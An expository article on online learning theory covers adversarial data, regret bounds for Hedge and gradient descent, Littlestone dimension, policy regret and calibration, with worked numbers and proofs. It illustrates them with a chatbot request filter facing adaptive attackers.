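# Online learning guarantees for adversarially chosen inputs, and what they say about single catastrophic failures

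## Predicting against an arbitrary sequence

In machine learning theory, online learning is the study of predictors that handle a stream of cases one at a time and must answer each case before learning from it. Most of statistics separates training from testing and treats the data in both as random draws from one source. Online learning drops the separation and, in its strongest form, the randomness, so the data may come from any source, including an opponent who picks each case to make the predictor fail. Its theorems bound totals or averages over the whole stream, and many hold for every possible stream.

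The subject grew out of game theory. Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, studied repeated games in which each round's payoff is a list of numbers instead of one, and asked when a player can steer the average payoff into a chosen region whatever the opponent does. A year later, James Hannan gave a randomised strategy whose average loss approaches that of the best single action in hindsight. Blackwell's method yields a strategy of Hannan's kind if the list has one entry per available action and each entry records how much the player has lost by not always playing that action, as *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach to Adversarial Online Learning* (2016) explains. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, brought the worst-case view to machine learning by counting the mistakes a learner makes when an adversary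 selects and orders the examples. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) wrote the first comprehensive book on the subject.

### The game

The game has two players, a learner that makes predictions and an adversary, which is whatever produces the data. It lasts T rounds of four steps each.

1. An input arrives.
2. The learner acts.
3. The learner finds out the outcome, that is, the right answer for this input.
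4. The learner incurs a loss, a number that measures how bad its action was.

Suppose an automated filter screens T = 10,000 requests to a chatbot and either blocks or allows each one. After each decision, a reviewer determines whether the request was harmful. The loss is 1 for a wrong decision in either direction and 0 for a right one, so the total loss is the number of wrong decisions. Most requests come from ordinary users, but some come from people who have studied the filter and write their requests to get past it.

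The example simplifies two things. First, real filters rarely find out the correct answer for every case. In his foreword to the textbook by Orabona (2019), *Online Learning*, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi mentions spam filters that get user feedback only on the emails that reach the inbox. Second, each loss in the example is 0 or 1, so no single round can add more than 1 to the total. Many of the theorems require bounded losses, usually between 0 and 1.

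### Three assumptions about the data

Machine learning usually assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every request comes from the same probability distribution and no request influences another. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption, requiring only that every reordering of the sequence be as probable as the original, so that the order carries no information. The remaining option is to assume nothing about how the sequence is generated.

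Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable. The converse nearly holds for infinite sequences, because de Finetti's theorem represents any exchangeable infinite sequence as a mixture of i.i.d. ones, as if someone had first picked a distribution at random and then drawn all the data from it. Vovk (2025), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, shows how far the two assumptions differ when the sequence is finite. If cards numbered 1 to N are shuffled and all dealt out, every order is equally likely, so the sequence is exchangeable, and no number repeats. But N i.i.d. draws produce each number from 1 to N exactly once with probability at most N!/N^N, which is about 0.6% for seven cards.

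In practice, people also obtain exchangeable data by shuffling. An operator can shuffle a log of old requests to get an exchangeable test set, however the log came about, but cannot shuffle requests that have not arrived yet.

When exchangeability holds, it gives a probability for the next round. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) sets out the argument behind conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of candidate answers meant to contain the true one. Each request gets a score for how odd it looks. If 99 past requests and the new one are exchangeable, and no two scores tie, the new request is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, so it lands among the five oddest with probability exactly 5%. The argument fails if an attacker can send the oddest request every time, because the requests are then not exchangeable.

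The same thing happens to an ordinary failure rate measured on random test inputs. If 99% of the test requests use plain wording and the filter misjudges 0.5% of those, while 1% are disguised and it misjudges half of them, the measured failure rate is just under 1%, or about 100 wrong verdicts in 10,000. If people then learn that disguises work, and disguised requests grow to 40% of the traffic, the same filter gets about 2,030 verdicts in 10,000 wrong. One person who finds a single wording that always passes can send it 10,000 times and get 10,000 wrong verdicts. The test rate is an average weighted by the test distribution, but whoever selects the inputs sets the weights. Estimating the rate again doesn't solve the problem because, as Orabona observes, the adversary can change the way the data arise as soon as the learner acts on an estimate.

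This can happen without malice. Gibbs and Candès built prediction sets for stock price volatility, meant to contain the true value on 90% of days. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, the version that never adjusted its error setting missed the realised volatility during the 2008 financial crisis. They displayed Fannie Mae and three other stocks, out of 12 examined, because the failure was clear there, so the case shows that such breakdowns happen but not how common they are.

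*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that no learner can do better than guess if the adversary settles each right answer by tossing a fair coin. In that case the filter gets about 5,000 verdicts wrong, so no theorem that covers every sequence can guarantee few errors. Such a theorem can bound the regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. It can also bound something the learner controls, such as how often a prediction set misses the right answer, because the learner can always make the set larger. Littlestone instead restricted the adversary, which may choose and order the inputs freely, but one unchanging rule from a known class must determine all the right answers.

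### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance, while an adaptive adversary chooses each outcome after seeing the learner's past actions. Someone who prepares a list of 10,000 requests and sends them to a filter in order, whatever the filter does, is oblivious. Someone who rewords each request based on which earlier ones got through is adaptive. An oblivious adversary may still be well informed, and may have written the list using a copy of the filter's code. An adaptive one may be harmless. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the examples of website users who get used to a new layout and come to dislike the old one, and of shoppers who try a discounted product, grow to like it and later pay full price.

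Even an oblivious adversary can make a deterministic learner err in every round. It runs its copy of the filter to predict each decision, then makes the request harmful if the filter will allow it and harmless if the filter will block it. The filter makes 10,000 errors. Yet at least one of the rules "always block" and "always allow" makes at most 5,000 errors on the same sequence, because exactly one of them is wrong on each request.

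The filter can avoid being wrong every round by computing a probability of blocking and then drawing a random number to decide. The adversary may know the code, every past draw and the current probability. If that probability is 60%, the worst the adversary can do is make the request harmless, and the filter errs with probability 60%. At 50%, the filter errs with probability one half whether the request is harmful or harmless. The current draw must stay hidden until the outcome is settled, because an adversary who saw it would know the verdict and could force an error every round. For this reason the standard protocol, which *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) lays out, has the learner and the adversary move simultaneously. An attacker who can rerun the filter with the same random seed breaks the protocol, but submitting the same request again does not, since the filter makes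 a new draw and the attempt counts as a new round.

The learner also has to draw new, independent randomness in each round, because if it reused one random number drawn at the start, its actions would gradually reveal that number. With fresh draws, bounds against an oblivious adversary carry over to an adaptive one, provided the learner sees the full outcome every round. *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader* proves this for one family of algorithms.

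In some games, the learner doesn't need to hide its choice from the adversary. Orabona opens his book with one in which the adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the loss is the squared difference. The learner has a good strategy even if the adversary picks after hearing the guess, because an intermediate guess limits the loss whether the number is high or low. A filter with only two possible verdicts has no intermediate option.

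Adaptive adversaries also complicate the meaning of regret. Regret compares the learner with a fixed action on the sequence that actually occurred, although the adversary might have responded differently to that action. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) constructs an adversary that looks only at the learner's first action. If the learner opens with one particular action, it suffers the maximum loss in every later round, whatever it does; otherwise it suffers no loss in any round. Its regret is zero in both cases, because all actions have the same loss within any round, even though a different first action would have avoided the losses in the first case. The paper defines "policy regret", which compares the learner's loss with what it would have been under the alternative action, and proves that no algorithm can keep policy regret small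 against every adaptive adversary. Algorithms can keep it small if the adversary's memory reaches back only a bounded number of rounds.

### Growth rates

The bounds in these theorems are functions of T. A bound of O(√T) means the total is at most some constant times √T once T is large enough. A total is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so its average per round goes to zero.

| Bound on the total | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 | Per round at T = 1,000,000 |
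|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 ln T | 22 | 41 | 59 | 0.00006 |
| √T | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| T^(2/3) | 22 | 464 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 × T | 5 | 500 | 50,000 | 0.05 |

The logarithmic row is Orabona's bound on the regret in the number-guessing game when the learner always guesses the average of the past numbers. This strategy works even if the future doesn't resemble the past, because one new number can shift an average of t numbers by at most 1/t. The best guess in hindsight therefore moves less and less, and the learner's guess can stay close to it. The √T row is the typical rate for choosing among a fixed set of actions. Chance alone produces deviations of that order. For example, the number of heads in 10,000 fair tosses has a standard deviation of 50, which is half of √10,000.

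A sublinear total can still rise. Under a √T bound, the filter may make 100 more errors than the best fixed rule over 10,000 requests and 1,000 more over a million, while the excess per request falls from 1% to 0.1%. Constants also matter, since a bound of 10√T guarantees nothing at T = 100, where it equals the largest possible loss. Plaut and colleagues are concerned with irreparable errors, so they ask for a subconstant bound, under which the total itself goes to zero as T grows. For example, a total of 1/√T is 0.01 at T = 10,000 and 0.001 at a million.

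### A long-run rate, a probability and a single round

The claim "5% of all rounds fail" describes a finished sequence, such as one with 500 wrong verdicts in 10,000 rounds. It doesn't involve probability, so it makes sense even if an opponent chose the sequence. A sequence-level guarantee is a theorem that bounds such a total or average for every sequence. Examples include regret bounds, bounds on calibration (the match between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies), and the long-run error rates that Gibbs and Candès prove for prediction sets on arbitrary data.

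The count does not show when the 500 failures occur. They may be spread evenly, fill the last 500 rounds, or fall on the 500 most important requests. Littlestone acknowledged this limit of his own mistake bounds: "we cannot say how early the learner will make the mistakes." An adversary can repeat one easy input for as long as it likes before presenting inputs the learner has not yet learned to answer.

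The claim that each round fails with probability 5% requires a probability distribution, and therefore an assumption about where the data come from. It neither implies nor follows from the claim that 5% of rounds fail. A filter that fails on every twentieth request has a 5% failure rate, but for anyone who knows the pattern, its failure probability in a given round is 0 or 1. Conversely, if a single random event with probability 5% disables the filter for all 10,000 requests, each round fails with probability 5%, but the total number of failures is either 0 or 10,000.

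If the remaining rounds are exchangeable, the probability of success in the next one equals the success rate over all of them, a fact that *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) uses in its proofs. Even then, the 5% is an average over possible histories. For i.i.d. data, *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) cites a bound on the average gap between standard conformal prediction's target failure probability and its actual failure probability given the data seen so far. The bound in round t is 1/(2√(t+1)) + 1/t, which is about 6 percentage points in round 100 and half a point in round 10,000.

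The two aims can also conflict. Independent failures with probability 5% give 500 failures in 10,000 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. A method that must keep its count closer to 500 than that on every sequence sometimes has to make its sets too large or too small, even when the data are i.i.d. Gui and colleagues show that this constraint does not worsen the order of growth of the error on i.i.d. data if the allowed gap between the long-run failure rate and its target shrinks like 1/√T or more slowly, but does if the gap has to shrink faster. At the strictest setting, where the count must always stay within a constant of its target, the method must in the worst case disagree with an ideal predictor, whose failure probability is exactly 5%, on a fixed share of all rounds.

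Neither a 5% failure rate nor a 5% failure probability supports the claim that a particular round will not fail. Certainty about a single round requires extra knowledge about the input or an action that cannot be wrong. For example, a prediction set that contains every possible answer never misses but carries no information, and a filter can avoid letting any harmful request through by blocking all 10,000 requests, including those from ordinary users.

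## Regret bounds

An adversary can make any filter wrong in about half of all rounds, so a bare error count says little about how well a learner has done. Regret measures the learner against an alternative on the same sequence. Suppose the filter has N blocking rules to choose from, for instance ten keyword lists, and follows one of them in each round. Write ℓ_t(i) for the loss that rule i would have incurred in round t, and a_t for the rule the learner followed. The external regret after T rounds is

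Regret = [ℓ_1(a_1) + … + ℓ_T(a_T)] − min over i of [ℓ_1(i) + … + ℓ_T(i)].

The best single rule in hindsight is called the comparator. If it makes 400 errors in 10,000 rounds and the learner's regret is 107, the learner made 507 errors. Nobody knows which rule is the comparator until the sequence ends, and the learner never needs to know. Regret can also be negative, because the learner can change rules between rounds while the comparator is fixed. Swap regret, a stricter measure, groups the rounds by the learner's choice and makes the same comparison within each group.

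Orabona motivates regret by first supposing that all the outcomes come from one fixed distribution. The ideal strategy would then be a single best guess, so it would be natural to compare the learner with that guess. Regret is the same comparison without assuming a fixed distribution. Orabona traces the idea to a 1951 review by the statistician Leonard Savage, who disliked the word "regret" because he found it emotionally charged.

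### Why the learner has to randomise

A deterministic filter has a regret of at least T/2 over T rounds against an adversary that predicts its every verdict, because the adversary makes each verdict wrong while one of the two constant rules is right at least half the time.

A more natural sequence can do the same damage to follow-the-leader, a sensible-looking method that uses whichever rule has the smallest total loss so far. In the number-guessing game, this means guessing the average of the past numbers, which works well. But suppose rule A loses ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while rule B loses 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. After round 1, B leads and then loses 1, so A takes the lead and then loses 1 in turn. Over 10,000 rounds, each rule loses about 5,000 and follow-the-leader loses about 10,000. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) shows that the method's regret is at most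 the number of times one rule overtakes another, which here happens in almost every round. If the losses are i.i.d. and one rule is better than the rest, that rule soon takes a lasting lead. Follow-the-leader's expected total loss then exceeds that rule's by less than a constant that does not depend on T, a result Seldin (2025) leaves for readers to prove in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*.

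### Hedge

Hedge, also called exponential weights, randomises its choices and changes their probabilities gradually. Seldin credits the algorithm to Vovk (1990) and to Littlestone and Warmuth (1994). The name "Hedge" comes from Freund and Schapire (1997).

1. Give each of the N rules a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick a rule at random, with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight, and follow it.
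3. Once the outcome is known, work out what every rule would have lost and multiply each rule's weight by e^(−η × its loss).
4. Return to step 2.

The number η is the learning rate. At η = 0 the learner always picks a rule uniformly at random, and as η grows without limit, Hedge turns into follow-the-leader. For ten rules and 10,000 rounds, the proof below gives η ≈ 0.043. At that rate, a rule with one more error than another has 96% of the other's weight, and a rule with 100 more errors has about 1.4%.

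The proof bounds the total weight from above and below. Let W_t be the total weight after round t, so W_0 = N. Let h_t be the learner's expected loss in round t over its own random pick, H the sum of h_t over all rounds, and L* the comparator's total loss.

1. In round t, each rule's share of the total weight is its probability p_t(i), so W_t / W_(t−1) equals the sum over all rules of p_t(i) × e^(−η ℓ_t(i)). This is the average of e^(−η × loss) when the learner draws a rule at random.
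2. Hoeffding's lemma concerns a random quantity X between 0 and 1 and states that the average of e^(−ηX) is at most e^(−η × mean of X + η²/8). The mean here is h_t, so W_t / W_(t−1) ≤ e^(−η h_t + η²/8).
3. Multiplying these ratios over all T rounds gives W_T ≤ N × e^(−ηH + η²T/8).
4. The total weight is at least the comparator's own weight, so W_T ≥ e^(−η L*).
5. Putting the two bounds together and taking logarithms gives −η L* ≤ ln N − ηH + η²T/8, which rearranges to H − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.
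6. The two terms on the right are equal when η = √(8 ln N / T), and their sum is then as small as possible. The result is

expected regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

For N = 10 and T = 10,000, the bound is about 107, or 0.011 per round. A simpler proof that replaces Hoeffding's lemma with the inequality e^x ≤ 1 + x + x²/2 for negative x gives a bound twice as large.

The number of rules enters only through its logarithm, so adding rules costs little:

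| Rules (N) | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 107 | 1,073 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 186 | 1,858 |
| 1,000,000 | 26 | 263 | 2,628 |

The proof doesn't depend on where the losses come from, so the inequality also holds if the adversary picks each round's losses after seeing the learner's earlier draws. The proof does require losses to lie between 0 and 1, and the bound grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. The inequality also concerns expected loss. In a single run of 10,000 rounds, the actual loss varies randomly around H with a standard deviation of at most 50, so an unlucky run can exceed the bound by an amount comparable to the bound itself.

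The recommended η requires knowing T in advance. A learner that doesn't know T can restart Hedge at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each time with η set for the coming block. Seldin shows that this multiplies the bound by at most about 3.4. Decreasing η every round, to 2√(ln N / t) in round t, gives a smaller bound of √(T ln N), or about 152 in the example.

Some rules, such as a keyword list written for one language, may give predictions only on some inputs. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) adapts the argument to these rules, called specialists. The comparison with each specialist covers only the rounds in which it was active, and the η/8 term accumulates only over those rounds.

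### How much regret is unavoidable

No algorithm can improve on Hedge's bound by more than a small amount in the worst case. Suppose the adversary sets each rule's loss in each round by tossing a fair coin. Any learner then has an expected loss of T/2, since past tosses don't help predict the next one. But regret is measured against the rule with the lowest total, which falls below T/2 by about √(T ln N / 2) when T and N are both large. Seldin calls it "extremely rare" for an upper and a lower bound to agree this closely, constants included. The match is looser with only ten rules. Over 10,000 rounds, each rule's total has a standard deviation of 50, and the lowest of the ten totals is on average about 77 below 5,000, so the best guarantee for this game is between 77 and 107.

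The coin tosses are random, but the conclusion also covers fixed sequences. If the average regret over random sequences is 77, at least one sequence must cause a regret of 77 or more, and an oblivious adversary could have chosen that sequence in advance.

The learner in this example performs as well as any fixed rule would be expected to, and its regret comes entirely from the comparator being chosen after the tosses. The example also needs rules that fail half the time. When the best rule makes few errors, Hedge's regret is much smaller than √T. The simpler proof gives H − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + (η/2) × H, because a loss between 0 and 1 is at least as large as its square. With η = 1 this becomes H ≤ 2L* + 2 ln N, so if one of ten rules never errs, Hedge's expected number of errors is at most 4.6, however long the sequence. If the best rule errs 100 times, η = 0.2 gives an expected total of at most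 124. Choosing that rate requires a rough estimate of L*.

### Online gradient descent

Many learners adjust continuous settings instead of choosing from a list. For example, a filter might compute a weighted sum of features of the request, and the learner chooses the weights. Online gradient descent, which Martin Zinkevich analysed in 2003, handles such problems when each loss is a convex function of the settings, meaning that the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The settings x_t must lie in a convex set (one without dents or holes) in which the longest distance between two points is D. After each round, the learner computes the gradient g_t, which points in the direction in which that round's loss rises fastest, and moves the settings the opposite way with step size η. If that takes them outside the set, the learner moves them to the nearest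 point inside.

The proof tracks the distance from the learner's settings to any fixed settings u. Expanding the square shows that one step changes the squared distance to u by at most −2η g_t·(x_t − u) + η²|g_t|², since moving back into the set can only bring the learner closer to u. Convexity ensures that g_t·(x_t − u) is at least as large as the regret of that round, ℓ_t(x_t) − ℓ_t(u). So whenever the learner does worse than u, the step pulls it towards u, apart from the small error term η²|g_t|². The squared distance starts at no more than D² and cannot fall below zero, which limits how often this can happen. Summing over all rounds, if no gradient is longer than L, gives

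regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηL²T/2,

and η = D/(L√T) brings the right-hand side down to DL√T. Orabona proves that an adversary can force a regret of at least √2/4 ≈ 0.35 times that amount, so the method is optimal up to a constant factor.

If a learner guesses a number between 0 and 1 and its loss is the absolute error, D and L are both 1, and the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 100. With the squared error instead, L is 2 and the bound is 200, although guessing the average of past numbers has a regret of at most 41. A fixed step size does not use the fact that the squared error curves upwards everywhere.

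Gradient descent can also replace Hedge, with the N probabilities as the learner's settings and the N rules' losses as the gradient. The gradient's length can be as large as √N, so the bound grows with √N instead of √(ln N). Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 447 for ten rules and above 140,000 for a million rules. The latter is useless because nobody can lose more than 10,000 in that many rounds.

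### Infinite classes of rules

Hedge's bound gives no guarantee when N is infinite, and many natural classes of rules are infinite. The theory for infinite classes starts from the case where some rule in the class is always right.

With a finite class of N rules, the halving algorithm handles this case without randomness. The learner keeps a list of the rules that have made no mistakes so far and gives the majority's answer. If that answer is wrong, at least half of the listed rules were wrong too, and the learner removes them. The perfect rule is never removed, so the learner makes at most log2 N mistakes over a sequence of any length, which means at most 3 for ten rules and 19 for a million. A deterministic learner can succeed here because at least one rule in the class must agree with all of the adversary's answers, so the adversary cannot declare every prediction wrong.

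The Littlestone dimension extends this count to infinite classes. It is the largest number of rounds d for which an adversary can declare every prediction wrong, against any deterministic learner, while some rule in the class still agrees with all the answers. Equivalently, d is the depth of the largest complete binary tree that has an input at each branching point and, for each path from top to bottom, a rule in the class that gives the answers along that path. A class of N rules has dimension at most log2 N, because a tree of depth d has 2^d paths and each needs a different rule.

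A learner can also guarantee no more than d mistakes. For each new input, it splits the remaining rules into those that answer "block" and those that answer "allow", and gives the answer of the group with the larger dimension. The two groups cannot both have dimension d, since joining their trees under the new input would make a tree of depth d + 1. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension of the remaining rules, and after d mistakes the dimension is zero and the learner makes no more.

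Some very simple classes fail this test. Suppose each request has a risk score between 0 and 1, and each rule blocks everything above some threshold. The adversary presents a score of 0.5 and declares the filter's verdict wrong. If the request was harmful, the true threshold is below 0.5, and the adversary next presents 0.25; if it was harmless, the next score is 0.75. The range of possible thresholds halves each time but never becomes empty, so the filter can be wrong in every round even though a perfect threshold exists. Randomising the filter's verdicts only reduces its errors to half of the rounds on average, since the adversary can choose each correct answer by coin toss. Plaut and colleagues recount that sublinear regret is possible exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite, and that this dimension is infinite for thresholds on the whole interval.

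The difficulty arises because the adversary can place inputs with unlimited precision. If the scores have only three decimal places, about a thousand thresholds are distinguishable, and the halving algorithm makes at most 9 mistakes. Plaut and colleagues also cite work on a smoothed adversary, which chooses a probability distribution for each input instead of the input itself and cannot concentrate that distribution too heavily on a small region. Against this adversary, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning, as it usually is with i.i.d. data. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the rules in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For thresholds it is 1, since no threshold blocks a lower score and allows a higher one.

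When no rule in the class is perfect, Hedge can still bound the regret if the class has a finite dimension d. For every set of at most d rounds, the construction creates a copy of the learner just described that reverses its own answer in those rounds and treats the reversed answer as correct. For each rule in the class, one of these copies gives exactly that rule's answers, because the original learner would have differed from the rule in at most d rounds. Hedge then chooses among the copies. With d = 3 and T = 10,000, there are about 167 billion copies and the regret is at most about 360. Running that many copies of a filter is impractical, so the construction only shows what is possible.

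### When every rule is poor

A regret bound doesn't limit how many errors the comparator makes. If each of the ten rules fails on 30% of the inputs, the best one makes 3,000 errors in 10,000 rounds, and Hedge's bound allows 3,107, or about 31%. With more rounds, the allowed rate gets closer to 30% but never falls below it. Hedge might do better on a particular sequence, for example when different rules are good at different times, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

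The designer can respond by adding rules. With a million rules, one of which fails on only 5% of inputs, the bound permits 763 errors over 10,000 rounds. The comparator may also be a schedule that switches between rules. Over the same 10,000 rounds, there are at most 10^6 × 8.3 × 10^17 schedules that use ten rules and switch at most five times. If each schedule is treated as a rule, Hedge has a regret of at most about 525 against the best of them. This adds errors on at most about 5% of rounds, relative to a comparator that can adapt to five changes in the attackers' behaviour. Neither approach helps against an attack that defeats every rule and schedule on the list, and the adversary is free to look for one.

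### Adversaries that react

Regret is also computed by replaying the same sequence for every alternative, which is a fair test only if the adversary is oblivious. Against an adaptive adversary, a learner can achieve small regret either by reducing its own losses or by provoking the adversary into making all the alternatives equally bad. For example, an algorithm would have very low regret if it found an action to which the adversary always responds with maximum losses and then repeated that action forever. Arora and colleagues write that such an algorithm would be "learning how to make its competitors look bad".

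Policy regret avoids this problem by accounting for how the adversary would have responded if the learner had played the alternative action from the start. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a learner with small policy regret must also have small external regret.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how far external regret and policy regret can diverge. In each round, two players either cooperate or defect. The learner loses 0.2 if both cooperate, 0.7 if both defect, 1 if only it cooperates and 0 if only it defects. Its opponent cooperates in round 1 and afterwards copies the learner's previous move. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that always defects loses about 7,000, but its external regret is zero because cooperating in any round would have lost more against the moves the opponent actually made. A learner that always cooperates loses 2,000 and has zero policy regret.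 Its external regret is 2,000, and grows linearly with the number of rounds, because the opponent cooperated every time and always defecting against those moves would have lost nothing.

Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee small policy regret. They use the adversary from the previous section, which punishes one particular opening action with the maximum loss in every later round. If the learner opens with that action with probability p, its policy regret is p(T − 1), because any other constant action loses nothing. With ten actions, the learner must open with at least one of them with probability 1/10 or more, so the adversary can target that action and force a policy regret of about 1,000 in 10,000 rounds. No learning algorithm can avoid this, because the learner chooses its opening action before it has received any information.

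Arora and colleagues recover a positive result by limiting the adversary's memory. An adversary has memory m if its losses depend on the current action and the m before it. Oblivious adversaries have m = 0, and a cost for switching actions has m = 1. The learner divides the rounds into blocks of length τ, sticks to one action throughout each block and gives the average loss to an ordinary algorithm as if the block were a single round. After the first m rounds of a block, the adversary can no longer remember anything from earlier blocks, so it responds as it would if the learner had always played the current action. If the ordinary algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

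τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer blocks reduce the middle term, which covers the rounds when the adversary still remembers the old action, but they leave the algorithm fewer blocks to learn from. When R grows like √J, the best block length gives policy regret of order T^(2/3).

This bound is sublinear but weak over moderate numbers of rounds. Arora and colleagues apply the method to EXP3, a relative of Hedge that receives only the loss of the action it took. With ten actions and m = 1, the leading term of their bound is about 5,050 for 10,000 rounds, or about 50% of the largest possible loss, and about 109,000 for a million rounds, or about 11%.

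Bounded memory also excludes the cases in which a single action matters most. An attacker who obtains a dangerous answer from a chatbot keeps it, whatever the filter does for the next m rounds. Arora and colleagues observe that bounded memory serves the same purpose as a condition in earlier work by Ryabko and Hutter, who proved that a learner can succeed in environments that allow rapid recovery from mistakes. Plaut and colleagues similarly note that in the standard online learning model, the learner's actions have no permanent effect on the environment.

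## Calibration against an adversary

A regret bound is only as useful as the best rule on the learner's list, whereas calibration does not require a list. It applies to forecasters, who announce a probability in each round instead of a verdict, and it compares those probabilities with what then happens. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the usual definition: in the long run, 30% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a probability of 30% occur, and the same holds for every other probability the forecaster uses.

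Experts can fall far short of this standard. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the political scientist Philip Tetlock on ten-year forecasts that pundits made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65% probability, but 15% of them came about. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios a 70% probability, but 12% of them came about.

### The calibration error

In each round, the forecaster announces a probability p of rain while the adversary chooses between rain and dry weather. Neither sees the other's current choice, but both see all earlier ones. Let n(p) be the number of rounds in which the forecaster announced p, and m(p) the number of those rounds in which it rained. Then

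calibration error = sum over all forecast values p of |m(p) − p × n(p)|.

Suppose a forecaster uses three values over 10,000 rounds:

| Forecast | Rounds | Rainy rounds predicted | Rainy rounds observed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,000 | 600 | 690 | 90 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,440 | 60 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 800 | 850 | 50 |

The calibration error is 200, or 0.02 per round. The forecaster predicted 2,900 rainy rounds in total and 2,980 occurred, a difference of 80. The calibration error is larger because surpluses and shortages of rain cancel only among rounds with the same forecast. For example, if it rained in 20% of one half of the rounds with a 10% forecast and in none of the other half, the gap at 10% would be zero.

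The error cannot exceed T. A forecaster is calibrated in the long run if the error is sublinear.

### Why the forecaster has to randomise

Dawid studied a Bayesian forecaster, who derives every forecast from a single probability distribution over all possible weather sequences (the prior). Under the prior, the forecaster will be calibrated in the long run with probability one. But the weather need not follow the prior, and Dawid doubted that any prior's forecasts would be calibrated on every sequence.

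*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows that no forecaster can stay calibrated when the chance of rain depends on the forecast in a certain way. If the forecast x is at most 50%, the chance of rain is x plus 50 percentage points; if x is higher, the chance is 100% minus x. So it rains 80% of the time after a 30% forecast, and 30% of the time after a 70% forecast. No forecast equals the chance of rain it produces, so every value the forecaster keeps using is wrong in the long run.

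A simpler adversary uses no randomness. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) presents a version in which it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. The weather is then the same every time a given forecast is made, so errors never cancel, and each round adds at least one half to the calibration error. After 10,000 rounds the error is at least 5,000. As with the deterministic filter, the adversary only has to work out the next forecast in advance.

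Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who may randomise can bring the average error as close to zero as desired, whatever the weather does. Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, describe a manoeuvre called forecast hedging, which gives an idea of how this is possible. Suppose it has rained too rarely on the 40% forecasts and too often on the 50% forecasts, by at least one round each. The forecaster now tosses a fair coin to choose between 40% and 50%.

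- If it stays dry, either the gap at 40% grows by 0.4 or the gap at 50% shrinks by 0.5.
- If it rains, either the gap at 40% shrinks by 0.6 or the gap at 50% grows by 0.5.

The calibration error falls by 0.05 on average in both cases. The adversary cannot prevent this because it has to choose the weather without seeing the coin flip. The forecaster doesn't need to know how likely rain is.

### Hart's proof

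*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof, dating from 1995, of Foster and Vohra's 1998 theorem. Hart recalls that several journals rejected their paper because the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report. The proof shows that with N possible forecast values and at least N³ rounds, the forecaster can keep the expected average error to at most 1/N. For example, with 100 possible values and 1,000,000 rounds, the bound is 0.01.

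1. Suppose for the moment that the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy, including how it randomises, but not the results of its random draws. From the history so far, the forecaster can then compute the probability that it will rain in the current round.
2. The forecaster rounds this probability to the nearest of the 100 values 0.5%, 1.5%, …, 99.5% and announces the result. Rounding shifts each forecast by at most 0.005, which adds at most 1,000,000 × 0.005 = 5,000 to the calibration error.
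3. Even if every forecast were exact, the number of rainy rounds would deviate from the prediction by chance. Over n rounds, the expected deviation is at most √n / 2. The sum of these deviations is largest when the forecaster uses all 100 values equally often. Each value then covers 10,000 rounds and deviates by at most 50, for a total of at most 5,000.
4. Together, the two parts come to at most 10,000, or 0.01 per round.
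5. Now drop the assumption that the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy. The game is finite, with 100 possible forecasts, two kinds of weather and a million rounds. John von Neumann's minimax theorem covers finite games in which both players may randomise. If the forecaster had no strategy that kept the expected average error at or below 0.01 against every adversary, the theorem would supply a single adversary strategy that pushed the error above 0.01 against every forecaster, even one who knew that strategy. Steps 1 to 4 rule this out.

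Step 5 turns "for every adversary there is a good reply" into "there is one reply that is good against every adversary". Hart points out that this inference is invalid in general, since every child has a mother but nobody is the mother of all children. It holds here because the game is finite and the players can randomise.

Using 100 values balances the two sources of error. Rounding contributes T/(2N), which shrinks as N grows, while chance contributes √(NT)/2, which grows with N because each value gets fewer rounds. Over a million rounds, rounding alone could contribute 50,000 with 10 values, and chance alone could contribute the same amount with 10,000 values. The two are equal at N = T^(1/3), which gives a calibration error of at most T^(2/3).

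| Rounds (T) | Forecast values (N) | Bound on the error | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

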